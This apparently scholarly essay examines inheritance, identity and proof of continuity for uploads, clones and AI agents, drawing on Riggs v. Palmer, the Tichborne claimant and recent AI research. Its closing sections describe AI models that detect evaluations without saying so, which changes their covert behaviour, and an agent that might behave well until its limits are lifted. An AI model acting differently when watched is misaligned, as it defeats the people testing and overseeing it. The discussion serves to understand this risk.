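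In the fourth case, the copy destroys Mara to take her place. Courts have faced similar cases with human heirs.

### Riggs v. Palmer

Francis Palmer, a farmer in New York State, made a will in 1880 that left small sums to his two daughters and most of his estate to his grandson Elmer, who lived with him. Two years later, Palmer showed signs of wanting to change it. Elmer, who was sixteen and knew what the will contained, poisoned his grandfather to stop him from changing it. The court's statement of the facts, in City Tech OpenLab's *Riggs v. Palmer* (2024), reduces the dispute to one question about the property, "can he have it?"

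A criminal court convicted Elmer of second-degree murder, and he served only four years. His aunts sued to cancel the gifts to him and lost at first. In *Preston v. Palmer*, the New York Supreme Court thought the case might prompt lawmakers to stop killers from inheriting, but held that the court could not do so itself.

New York's highest court reversed that decision in 1889. The Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Riggs v. Palmer* quotes both the majority and the dissent at length. Judge Earl, for the majority, admitted that the statutes on wills, read literally, gave the property to the murderer. But he reasoned that lawmakers had written them to carry out the wishes of the dead, and he could not believe they had meant to reward someone for killing the person whose wishes were at stake. He also relied on common-law maxims that nobody may profit from his own fraud, take advantage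 of his own wrong, base a claim on his own iniquity or acquire property by his own crime.

Earl denied that this punished Elmer further, because it took nothing that had been his. Until the murder Elmer had only a hope of inheriting, since he might have died first or his grandfather might have disinherited him. Earl wrote that Elmer "made himself an heir by the murder".

Judge Gray dissented. The legislature had set out how people could make and revoke wills, and he thought judges had no power to add another way. In his view, taking the farm from Elmer amounted to writing a new will for Francis, perhaps in favour of people Francis would not have chosen, and it added to the sentence another court had already given Elmer. The legal scholar William Meyer, whose history of the case the Historical Society cites, found that most American courts rejected the decision before it became a landmark.

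Legislatures have since written the rule into statutes. California's *Probate Code section 250* bars anyone who "feloniously and intentionally kills" the owner from taking under a will, a trust or the intestacy rules. Utah's current statute, *Effect of homicide on intestate succession, wills, trusts, joint assets, life insurance* (Utah Code, 2026), also cancels the killer's appointment as executor, trustee or agent. A Utah court can usually disinherit someone without waiting for a conviction if it finds that he more probably than not committed the homicide, and it can freeze his assets while it decides.

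### Whether a copy could escape the rule

Suppose Mara survives the scan, and her copy poisons her and goes on living in her house. The heirs cite *Riggs*. The copy replies as follows.

1. The rule stops a killer from acquiring property through the victim's death.
2. The copy is Mara.
3. So Mara is alive, and the 900,000 was hers all along.
4. So the copy has acquired nothing through a death, and the rule doesn't apply.

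Earl's reasoning seems to support the copy here, since he said that the court was taking nothing from Elmer that he already owned.

The weakness is in the second premise. On the day before the poisoning, two people were in the house, and one was planning to kill the other. Even theories favorable to copies don't make them one person. On Lewis's view, they were different persons who had shared a past, and on Walker's, they were two tokens of one type. The copy may be Mara in one of these senses, but it is not the woman it killed, who owned the money.

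Nozick's theory gives the copy a better argument. While both are alive, the woman is the closer continuer. Once she is dead, the copy is the closest, so on one way of applying the theory it becomes Mara. But then it has made itself Mara by murder, much as Elmer made himself an heir. The maxim against basing a claim on one's own iniquity isn't limited to inheritance, so it applies here too. A court could accept Nozick's account of identity and still refuse to let the copy benefit from the murder.

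The wording of a statute could cause more trouble than the metaphysics. Utah's law defines both the "decedent" and the "killer" as individuals, and its provision for unusual cases covers "one who kills another". If a court held that copies were not individuals in law, a copy could not be a "killer" under the statute. The copy would gain little from this, because it probably couldn't own anything either. The main danger is that a human heir might use such a copy as a weapon. The court should then look at what the heir had done.

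The rule also has limits that protect the copy. Suppose Mara had made it joint owner of the 900,000, with everything going to whichever of them lived longer. Under Utah law, the killing would split the joint property into separate shares, so the copy would keep its own 450,000. Mara's 450,000 would go to her estate, leaving 360,000 for the charity and the heirs after her debts of 90,000 were paid.

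A guilty copy might duplicate and then delete itself so that its claim passes to a copy that looks innocent. A New York case suggests how a court might respond. New York Appellate Digest's *Husband, Criminally Responsible for the Death of His Mother-in-Law, Could Not Inherit* reports that judges applied *Riggs* to a man who would have received his victim's property indirectly, through his late wife's estate. The duplicate would have a much weaker case than a widower's innocent relatives, since it remembers planning the murder and was created to collect the proceeds.

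If a technician killed Mara and ran her scan without her knowledge, the upload has killed nobody, so the rule doesn't bar it from inheriting. It still needs a will in its favour, or a convincing argument that it is Mara, and a court should make sure none of the money reaches the technician.

Muzyka raises a less sinister case, in which the original is in a permanent coma and the upload has to decide whether to end life support. He notes that people could see ending it as suicide, as euthanasia or as something like discarding a faulty organ. Spouses and adult children often make such decisions for human patients, even when they stand to inherit, and the upload may know better than any relative what Mara would have wanted. But her death would leave it with her place in the world as well as her money, which is a good reason to have someone with nothing at stake review its decision.

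### "She would have agreed"

A copy that has harmed nobody may still have no gift or will to rely on. It might argue, "I share her values, so she would have agreed." This argument has several steps when written out in full.

1. The copy has Mara's values.
2. So it wants whatever Mara would have wanted.
3. It wants her estate.
4. So Mara would have agreed to its having the estate.
5. A transfer is legitimate if the owner would have agreed to it.
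6. So the copy may take the estate.

Even if the first step is true, the second doesn't follow. Mara values sleeping in her own bed, and her copy, with exactly the same values, wants to sleep in that bed too. But Mara doesn't want the copy to sleep there. Two people can be rivals because they are exactly alike, as happens with AI agents whose goals refer to the agents themselves.

Circumstances matter as well as values. The copy faces life without any money as it decides what Mara would have said, whereas she would have decided beforehand, perhaps with her nephew in the next room. If she is alive and objecting, there is no need to guess her answer.

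The fourth step may still be true in some cases. If Mara chose a destructive scan, paid for thirty years of computer time and moved her savings to an account the upload could open, she very probably meant the upload to have those savings. But her actions are evidence of *actual* consent. A court can sometimes act on such evidence, although the formal requirements for wills exist partly to stop judges from guessing.

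Hypothetical consent is consent that someone would have given but didn't. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weak one. In his example, he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he didn't know its value, but on Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. A buyer who never made the offer has no right to the painting for $100 on Wednesday just because Dworkin would have accepted on Monday.

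Doctors operate on unconscious patients who would have agreed because they cannot ask, waiting would be dangerous, and the operation is for the patient's benefit. What the patient would have said guides the treatment, while the emergency justifies acting without an answer. Mara's copy can also say that it cannot ask her once she is dead, but the benefit goes to the copy, and a court could take six months to decide without causing serious harm.

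In *Riggs*, Earl also used a hypothetical question. He borrowed from Francis Bacon the idea that a judge should imagine asking the lawmaker whether he had meant to include the case at hand. But Earl was interpreting a general law, and he used the imagined answer to stop someone from profiting. A copy that imagines Mara's answer in order to take her money is asking the court to write her a new will, which is what Gray feared.

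#### People whose agreement is also missing

Even if Mara had consented, her consent would cover only what she had a right to give away. She could not cancel the 90,000 she owes her creditors by saying she would rather the upload had it. While she lives, her heirs are in a weaker position than her creditors because they can only hope to inherit, as Elmer could before the murder. If she dies without a will, they acquire a right to the estate, and a will she *might* have written doesn't remove that right.

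The charity can lose a great deal by waiting. Suppose Mara had promised it a third of what remained at her death, or 270,000 out of 810,000. If the upload counts as Mara and runs for another fifty years, the charity must wait that long for its money. If it could have earned 3% a year, 270,000 in fifty years is worth only about 62,000 today. Mara's agreement to the takeover wouldn't make up the difference. An upload that cared about the charity as she did might pay at once, and offering to do so would be more persuasive than saying it shared her values.

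### When earlier values may bind a later self

If Mara did leave instructions, she might have ordered the upload's operators to switch it off if it ever lost interest in the hospice. Philosophers have argued over a similar question about advance directives, documents in which people state how doctors should treat them if they can no longer decide for themselves.

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin discussed a real woman with Alzheimer's disease, known as Margo, who seemed strikingly happy. She enjoyed her mystery novels, although she no longer read the pages in order, and painted much the same picture again and again. Dworkin asked what doctors should do if, years earlier, Margo had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness she developed once she had dementia.

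Dworkin thought they should respect it. People have *experiential* interests in enjoying things, and Margo still had those. They also have *critical* interests in making something of their lives as a whole, which depend on their convictions about what a good life is. Margo could no longer form such convictions, so in his view the ones she had formed earlier kept their authority. Letting the competent Margo decide for the later one respected her autonomy.

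Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, disagreed in her 1995 article *Dworkin on Dementia*. She argued that people who sign such documents often know little about what dementia is like and cannot revise their opinion once they find out. Many also don't think of their lives as a story that needs the right ending. She thought a contented patient's present interests deserved protection even when they conflicted with an earlier document. In earlier work, Dresser drew on Parfit to ask whether a patient whose psychology has greatly changed is still the person who signed.

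The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's can still *value* things, even if they can't work out how to achieve what they value. A patient distressed at failing her family, for example, cares about more than pleasure. On this view, Dworkin sets too high a standard for giving authority to a patient's present wishes, and carers should help such patients live by the values they have now.

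Neither side gives Mara much power over a lucid upload. Dworkin's argument applies only when the later self has lost the capacity to decide, and a competent person can revoke her own directive at any time. The upload can reason about the hospice at least as well as Mara could. If it is Mara, it can revoke her order, and if it is somebody else, Mara had no authority to order its death. Dresser's worry about ignorance is also stronger here, because nobody yet knows what being an upload is like.

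The instructions would carry more weight if a fault left the upload confused and unable to decide. Mara's earlier wishes would then be some of the best evidence about how to repair it, including which of its surviving attachments she had cared about most. Whoever repaired it would also have to weigh what the damaged upload could enjoy or suffer.

Money is simpler. If Mara gives 100,000 to the hospice before the scan, the upload cannot take it back, even if its view of hospices changes, because the money is gone. Parfit's Russian could have bound his later self in the same way by giving away his land, if he had already owned it. Earlier values can therefore control a later self's resources without having any authority over that self.

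### Writing for a future claimant

#### Trusts for people in cryonic storage

Cryonics companies store bodies or heads at very low temperatures in the hope that future technology will revive them. Nobody has been revived, and people in storage are legally dead, so their wills take effect and their property goes to others. Some customers have therefore put money in trusts to support them if they are revived.

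One obstacle is that many legal systems limit how long a trust can hold property for a beneficiary who doesn't exist yet, although several American states have extended or abolished the limit. Another is that whoever sets up the trust has to describe who will count as the revived person, and each possible description admits or excludes different claimants.

| A revived person is someone with | Admits | Excludes |
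|---|---|---|
| Mara's stored brain, working again | A patient who wakes with amnesia | An upload made from the brain |
| Mara's genome | A clone who remembers nothing | An upload |
| Mara's memories and values | An upload, or several | A patient who wakes with amnesia |
| The approval of a named panel | Whoever the panel chooses | Everyone else |

A description is useful because nobody has to prove identity. If the deed gives the money to anyone who has Mara's memories and values, an upload can qualify whether or not it is numerically identical to her. But the drafter has to consider what happens if two claimants fit the description. The safest deed would probably combine a description with a panel, and say what happens to the money if no one qualifies.

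The trustees may also prefer that no one claims the trust. If 810,000 grew at 2% a year above inflation for 150 years, it would be worth about 15.8 million in today's money. If fees took half of the growth each year, it would be worth about 3.6 million. A trustee who collects those fees for as long as Mara stays frozen should not decide whether she has come back.

#### A clone's place in the family

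Lawyers could treat a human clone as the original's child, because she comes from the original and belongs to a later generation. They could also treat her as a late-born twin, because nearly all her DNA comes from the original's parents in the same combination. Or they could ignore the genes and treat whoever arranged her birth and raised her as her parents.

The choice of the clone's legal parents could decide who gets Mara's estate if she leaves no will. Suppose Mara's only other living relative is her nephew, the son of her dead brother, and the clone is born in time to inherit. If the clone is legally Mara's child, she would normally take the whole estate of 810,000. If she is Mara's sister, she would probably share it equally with the nephew, at 405,000 each. If her legal parents are the family who raise her, she would inherit from them and take nothing from Mara.

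The third approach seems best for the child, who needs parents able to look after her more than she needs an inheritance. It also avoids giving the original's parents, if they are still alive, a new child they never agreed to have. Mara could still leave the clone money by naming her in a will. None of these approaches depends on whether the clone shares Mara's values, which seems right because children's inheritance rights don't normally depend on shared values either.

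#### Rights over a digital replica

Companies already make digital replicas, unlike clones and frozen patients, although the replicas are far cruder than an upload. In *Who Owns My AI Twin?*, Jurcys, Greenwald and colleagues (2026) define an AI twin as a digital entity that replicates key aspects of a particular person, such as her knowledge, personality, values and voice. They argue that she should be its moral and legal owner, because personal data belongs to the individual it comes from or concerns, and a twin made from that data should too.

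This rule is attractive for chatbots because it would stop a company from renting out an imitation of Mara without asking her. But data often concerns several people. Mara's sister wrote half the messages between them, and she might not want a machine trained on them. Owning data also doesn't always mean owning what someone else makes from it.

A stronger objection arises if the twin is good enough to have standing. Muzyka recalls that Roman law classed a slave as a "talking instrument", and an upload that Mara owned would be in much the same position. Ownership would also defeat any claim it had to succeed her, because when she died the upload would be part of her estate, and her nephew could inherit it.

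Karpus and Strasser (2025) draw on Parfit in *Persons and their Digital Replicas* to suggest that a replica could be an extension of someone's personhood even if it isn't identical to her. They ask whether that relation could give her privileged rights over making replicas and over the psychological data required. Such rights might let Mara veto a replica without making her the owner of any resulting mind. That seems a better model than ownership for anything that might be able to suffer.

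Karpus and Strasser describe a case in which consent worked as intended. Strasser and several colleagues trained a language model on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writings, with his explicit permission. They agreed with him that nobody else would have access to the replica, DigiDan, and that it would not outlive him. They deleted it after he died. Eugenia Kuyda, by contrast, made a chatbot from her saved conversations with a close friend after he was killed in a traffic accident and could no longer agree or refuse. She acted out of love and had taken part in every conversation she used, but she still had to rely on what he would have wanted.

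Deleting DigiDan was easy to justify because there is no good evidence that a language model of that kind can suffer or wants to continue existing. The same agreement about a full upload would be an agreement to kill someone, which Mara could not authorise by signing it.

### Who may recognise a successor

Somebody has to apply instructions, and the dispute over the next Dalai Lama concerns who has that authority. Tibetan Buddhists regard each Dalai Lama as a reincarnation in a line that goes back to the fifteenth century. The present one, Tenzin Gyatso, is the fourteenth. In July 2025, just before his ninetieth birthday, he confirmed in *Statement Affirming the Continuation of the Institution of Dalai Lama* (Dalai Lama, 2025) that there would be another after him. He said that his own office, the Gaden Phodrang Trust, had sole authority to recognise the successor, after consulting the heads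 of the Tibetan Buddhist traditions.

The Dalai Lama had given his reasons in a 2011 statement, where he wrote that only the person who is reborn has legitimate authority over where he is reborn and how others recognise him. The trust's authority therefore comes from the original's instructions, as an executor's does.

China's government claims the authority for itself. In 2007 its State Administration for Religious Affairs issued the *Management Measures for the Reincarnation of Living Buddhas in Tibetan Buddhism*. According to the International Campaign for Tibet, which translated and opposes them, the measures require government approval for every reincarnated lama. The Week's *Dalai Lama says his institution will continue* (2025) reports that Beijing has said it would approve the successor through a centuries-old ritual. The ritual, which officials of China's Manchu dynasty proposed in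 the 1790s, is the drawing of lots from a golden urn. The Dalai Lama maintains that it has actually decided the choice of only one Dalai Lama.

He also objects that communists who reject rebirth have no business regulating it. This is a good objection if the government claims to have found the reborn person, but a weaker one if it claims only to control who may hold a religious office, since an atheist official can register a bishop. But granting a candidate an office does not show that the candidate is the continuation of an earlier person.

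Tibetan practice separates recognition as a successor from continuity of mind. The Dalai Lama explains that a reincarnation's main purpose is to continue the predecessor's unfinished work. A lama who is an ordinary being may instead appoint a disciple or a young person as his "emanation", even while he is still alive, and the two need not share what Buddhists call a mind-stream. Such a successor takes on the work with the lama's consent and without claiming to be the same person.

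Choosing the recogniser in advance doesn't guarantee an honest decision. The 2011 statement says that managers of wealthy lamas' estates have used improper methods to identify reincarnations. The people in the original's household may know him best but may also have property to protect.

It also does not guarantee a single answer. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The Dalai Lama's Succession*, published in August 2026, expects China and the trust each to select a candidate, and argues that India's response will largely determine the outcome. Outlook India's *Dalai Lama Succession* reports that the Tibetan administration in exile is preparing for competing claims. The Tribune's *China has no authority over Dalai Lama's succession* reports that the administration's head, Penpa Tsering, insisted in Prague in October that only the trust could decide. He cited the 1995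 disappearance of the boy recognised as the eleventh Panchen Lama, another leading figure in Tibetan Buddhism. Control over the Panchen Lama's line matters for the Dalai Lama's because an earlier Panchen Lama helped to recognise the thirteenth Dalai Lama.

The American commission wants Congress to treat the trust as the only legitimate authority and to reject any successor China installs, according to ETV Bharat's *Open Channel With India On Succession Contingency Planning To The Dalai Lama* (2026). If Congress agreed, the United States would choose between rival successors based on who selected them, without examining either child.

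Mara could make a similar arrangement on a smaller scale by naming three people in a trust deed to decide whether a claimant qualified. A court would probably accept their honest decision about money she had put into the trust. Their decision wouldn't bind her creditors, who never agreed to the arrangement, or the official who decides whether to issue a death certificate. She would be wise to leave out her nephew, who inherits if the upload fails, and anyone the upload could afford to pay.

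## How a claim of continuity can be proved or faked

The three people named in Mara's trust deed may agree that only a successor with her memories and values should have the money, but they would still have to find out whether the upload in front of them has either. This evidential question is separate from the constitutive question of what makes something the continuer. A passport is good evidence of who a traveller is, but she doesn't become someone else if she loses it, and a thief who steals it doesn't become her.

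An upload made from Mara with perfect care might have no records to prove it if a fire destroyed the laboratory's files, while a fraud might have convincing documents. If continuity is judged by values, having Mara's values is part of what makes the upload her successor, but its *answers* about its values are only evidence that it has them.

| Evidence | What it can show | How someone could fake it |
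|---|---|---|
| A record of how the successor was made | That it came from Mara, and what anyone altered on the way | Forge the record or bribe whoever keeps it |
| Private knowledge | That information from Mara reached the claimant | Read her diary, question her friends or steal the scan |
| Tests of values and choices | That the claimant talks and acts as she would have, at least during the test | Study her and rehearse |
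| The word of people who knew her | That the claimant seems like Mara to them | Find witnesses who want to believe it or stand to gain |

Only the record bears directly on descent. Mara's niece could pass a test of values without deceiving anyone, because she really does share them.

Private knowledge is better evidence than it may seem. Suppose Mara writes down what she said to her father on the day he went to prison, seals the page in an envelope and tells nobody. A claimant that can repeat her words has almost certainly received something from her mind. But a thief with her stored scan might extract the sentence and teach it to a chatbot. Asking for the words also works only once, since everyone at the hearing learns the answer. And a genuine upload could fail the test because the scan lost her memory of that afternoon.

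### The Tichborne claimant

Roger Tichborne, the heir to an English baronetcy and its estates, disappeared in a shipwreck in 1854, aged 25. His mother, Lady Tichborne, refused to believe that he had drowned. After hearing rumours that he had reached Australia, she advertised there, offering a reward for news of him. In 1866 a butcher from Wagga Wagga who called himself Thomas Castro claimed to be Roger. He travelled to Europe, and Lady Tichborne accepted him at once as her son.

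Most of the family thought he was an impostor. Roger had grown up in France and spoke French, but the butcher knew none. A school friend testified that he had tattooed Roger's arm, but the butcher's arm had no tattoo. The butcher's claim to the estates collapsed in 1872. A jury later convicted him of perjury, finding that he was Arthur Orton, the son of a London butcher. The court sentenced him to fourteen years in prison.

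Lady Tichborne's recognition of the claimant was weaker evidence than a mother's recognition would usually be, because she had wanted her son back for twelve years and could explain any discrepancy by how much a man can change in that time. Her acceptance also made other people's acceptance weaker evidence. Anyone who believed in the claimant would naturally reminisce with him, and he could repeat what he heard to the next person. Ten such witnesses are much weaker evidence than ten people who have never spoken to each other.

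The relatives who rejected him also had an interest in the outcome, because the estates had passed to Roger's infant nephew. The evidence about his French and the tattoo was more useful than either side's feelings about him, because it didn't depend on what anyone hoped. Mara's panel would have less of this kind of evidence, since an upload has no body to inspect.

An impostor can now copy a voice as well. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024) reports an experiment in which listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The median listener said "same" every time when both clips were real recordings of one speaker, and still did so 83.3% of the time when one clip was an AI clone of the speaker's voice.

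Written conversation gives friends more evidence of who they are talking to, though perhaps not enough. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built an imitation of one member of their team from ten years of that person's messages. Twenty friends and colleagues each chatted for up to ten minutes with the real person and the imitation, without knowing which was which. Thirteen picked the real person, which is too close to the ten expected from guessing to show that they could tell the two apart. In ten further rounds, the imitation competed with one of the person's friends, and the judges took the imitation for the real person in seven, which could also be chance.

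The rules helped the machine by barring questions that a panel would ask, such as what one friend had given another for a birthday. Familiarity with the person also seems to help judges in other set-ups. In the *Individual Turing Test* (2026), five strangers found some simulated replies at least as plausible as a person's real ones, but seven acquaintances chose the real replies most often. These groups are too small to show how far a court should trust a friend's judgement.

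### Why stated values are weak evidence

People can tell what Mara valued from her donation records, her speeches at the hospice, and friends who can list the causes she cared about. An impostor could learn all of this in a week and would then sound as consistent as Mara did, if not more so.

People who have published their views are especially easy to imitate. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) describes an experiment in which Daniel Dennett answered ten questions, and a version of GPT-3 trained on his writings produced four answers to each. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work tried to pick out his real answer from the five. They succeeded 51% of the time, well above the 20% expected from guessing, but they knew his work professionally, and GPT-3 is now a very old model.

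#### How much of a person a simulation reproduces

Researchers have since tried simulating people who are not famous. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, used an AI interviewer to question 1,052 Americans about their lives for two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer a standard social survey as that person would. It matched about 69% of the person's answers. When the people took the survey again two weeks later, they gave the same answer only 81% of the time, so the model reproduced their answers 85% as well as they did themselves.

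In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues ran the simulations on Claude Opus 5.5 and gave the model people's survey responses as well as their interviews. The model matched 72.8% of people's answers, while people who answered the questions again matched 79.5% of their own earlier answers. Always giving the most common answer, which requires no knowledge of the individual, would have matched 59.3%. The simulation therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency.

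It did much worse at predicting choices. The participants had also played five games for money, in which they decided, for example, how much to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' predictions were off by 0.29 on average. Guessing the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28, and when people played again, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. A two-hour interview and a long questionnaire helped the model predict people's opinions but not what they would do with money.

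Results on unfamiliar questions are less impressive. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built simulations of people from their answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the simulations' answers with the people's own in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The simulations scored 74.8% for accuracy on a measure that gives partial credit, so an answer one step off on a seven-point scale scores 83%. Random answers scored 62.9%, and a model given no information about the person scored 73.4%. The correlation between people's answers and their simulations' answers, calculated separately for each outcome, averaged 0.20, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relation.

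The reason seems to be that most of the accuracy comes from knowing what people in general say. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, compared simulations in four datasets with a method that predicts the average answer to each question. The average did better in all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. Among people who had answered the same questions twice, about 61% of the variation in how they departed from the average was stable. Most of that stable part was specific to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but can't stand cilantro. The simulations recovered about a tenth of it, while a person's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%.

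Giving a model samples of a person's writing doesn't reliably help it answer as that person would. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave GPT-4 and three open models people's Facebook posts and had them answer a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person. The posts did not consistently improve the answers, and the models did best on people whose personalities were close to average. Better use of the material may help. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), a system that identified which of a person's past answers were relevant to each new question raised exact matches from about 57% to 62%, over 600 cases.

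So the panel should ask questions on which Mara's views were unusual, preferably ones she had once answered in private, rather than whether cruelty is wrong. It should expect even a genuine claimant to contradict her sometimes, since people change about a fifth of their own survey answers within two weeks. A claimant that never contradicts anything Mara wrote may have studied her writing to prepare.

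Choices are harder to rehearse than opinions, but money at stake distorts them. An impostor hoping for 810,000 would give 1,000 to the hospice if it thought the panel was watching.

### What a pass is worth

How far a successful interview should move the panel depends on how often impostors succeed too, and on how many impostors there are. Suppose that one claimant in ten is true. A true claimant passes the values interview 95% of the time, and a well-prepared impostor passes 60% of the time. The chance that a claimant who passes is true is

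(0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 0.15

The interview raised the probability from 10% to about 15%. Suppose the panel also checks a record of origin, which true claimants can produce 99% of the time and impostors 1% of the time.

| Stage | True claimants left | Impostors left | Chance that a remaining claimant is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| After passing the interview | 95 | 540 | 15% |
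| After also producing a record | About 94 | About 5 | 95% |

Most of the increase in probability comes from the record, which alone would have raised it from 10% to about 92%. The interview is much better at excluding people. Of the 365 claimants who fail it, only five have true claims, so a failure lowers the probability from 10% to 1.4%.

The 95% assumes that the two tests are independent, meaning that an impostor who passes one is no more likely than other impostors to pass the other. That assumption could easily be wrong, because the technician who forges a scanning record also has access to the scan and could use it to coach the impostor. If all nine impostors with forged records pass the interview for this reason, the final probability is about 91%. That is slightly lower than with the record alone, because the interview now removes a few true claimants and none of these nine impostors.

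How hard the record is to forge also matters. If impostors could produce a convincing record 10% of the time, passing both tests would bring the probability to only about 64%. The panel would do better to spend its money on a second, separately kept copy of the record than on a longer interview.

### Hashes and fingerprints for AI systems

The new version of Mara's agent can have a better record than any upload of her could, because a model's weights are a computer file. A cryptographic hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single number in the file produces a completely different string, and for modern hash functions, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If the developer publishes the hash of the old agent's weights today, Mara can check next year whether a file is identical to the original.

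Two copies of the weights have the same hash, so a match can't show which of them has authority over a user's account. The check doesn't cover the notes about her unless someone hashes those too, and it doesn't prove that the service answering her messages is running the file she checked.

Comparing hashes doesn't work after fine-tuning. Even slight retraining produces a hash as different from the old one as an unrelated model's would be, so the hashes can't show whether the change was small or whether the new model descends from the old one at all. The developer can supply that information in a signed log that lists the hash of the old weights, the training data and the hash of the new weights. But unless someone can repeat the training and get the same result, the log shows only what the developer claims happened.

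Model fingerprints are meant to show whether one model descends from another. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) distinguishes them from watermarks, which a developer must add before releasing a model. A fingerprint uses features the model already has, such as patterns in its weights or internal activity. A good fingerprint must be robust, so that a descendant still resembles its source after fine-tuning or compression, and unique, so that an unrelated model with the same architecture does not.

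Some methods work just by querying the suspect model. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes one that uses specially designed prompts to reveal a model's characteristic preferences between words, and reports tests on five base models and about 700 suspects. *Stemma* (2026) presents a harder test, with 14 source models and descendants produced by fine-tuning, merging, compression and distillation. It also includes models with similar designs and training but separate origins, the AI counterpart of the like-minded stranger.

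A fingerprint that survives fine-tuning is a poor test of values because it will still match even if fine-tuning has made the agent dishonest. A match is evidence that the new agent came from the old one, but not that it kept the old one's values.

A fingerprint based on values can have the opposite fault. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies models by the internal patterns behind their refusals. These patterns survived ordinary fine-tuning and merging, but attacks designed to remove a model's safety training could disrupt them. If Mara's agent failed this test, she would have good reason to worry about its values, but it might still be a direct descendant.

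### Traits that pass unseen

Even a complete and honest training log may not show where a model's values came from. Cloud and colleagues discovered that a model can pick up another model's traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and reproduces the effect.

1. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves a certain animal, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
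2. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers.
3. They train a student model on the lists, without telling it about the animal.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

Before training, one model named the wolf as its favorite animal about 9% of the time. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, it did so up to 50% of the time. The training data contained only numbers, so someone who read every line would have found no mention of wolves.

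The effect is fragile. The 50% figure came from a test that began with the same standard instructions as the training, and without them it fell to about 13%. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small addition to the weights, and disappeared when they retrained all the weights. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) likewise found that it was typically absent under full retraining, but that it could become strong under methods that limit how far the model may change. A cautious developer might choose those same methods to keep an agent's character intact.

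*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the transfer is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, though researchers have reported some transfer between different models. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the finding from favourite animals to more complex dispositions and skills, which were weaker in the students than in their teachers.

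A student model may not acquire exactly the trait its teacher had. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured 30 traits at a time in five open models. In 678 of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own, often a closely related one. For example, a teacher that liked emerald could make its student fonder of green. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) adds that earlier studies could not show whether a student had taken on the teacher's preference or only the concept. This distinction matters to any claim that a model's values descend from its teacher's, because a model that keeps mentioning owls may not value them.

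If the developer trains Mara's new agent on the old one's bookkeeping, the new agent might inherit some of the old one's reluctance to buy tobacco shares, even when nobody included an example of it. But if the bookkeeping came from an agent that favoured a particular bank's funds, the new agent might inherit that preference instead. The log should therefore record which models produced the training data, what the data contained and how the developer used it.

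Inspecting the student afterwards is difficult when nobody knows what to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that earlier detection methods required knowing the trait in advance. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* offers a way to read acquired traits directly from the change in the student's weights. If such methods prove reliable for values, Mara could learn more from them than from an interview.

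### Testing a model that can tell it is being tested

An interview is also weaker evidence when the claimant recognises it as one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models it examined distinguished internally between test prompts and prompts from ordinary use. A simple statistical probe of their internal activity could separate the two, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

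A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute on two of Anthropic's models. When the institute asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified test situations 12.5% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, 45.5% of the time. But Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested unprompted 11.0% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 2.3%. An examiner who relied on unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model noticed tests less often.

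Noticing a test can also change what a model does. When researchers added reasoning about being tested to a model's written thoughts, or removed it, the model's rate of covert action changed. A good result may therefore mean that the agent has Mara's scruples, or that it has learned what examiners like to see. A bad result is easier to interpret, since an agent that buys tobacco shares when it thinks someone is checking is unlikely to be more careful in private.

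People behave better under observation too, and an upload answering questions about its values would know why the panel was asking. But Mara can watch an AI agent in ways that would be hard to justify with a person. She could run it on copies of her real accounts, give it ordinary requests with no sign of a test, and compare its choices with those it makes in an obvious test. She could also let it manage 1,000 for six months before trusting it with the rest. This would catch an agent that was careless or had drifted, but it might miss one patient enough to behave well until the limit was lifted, so she would be wise to keep some limit in place.
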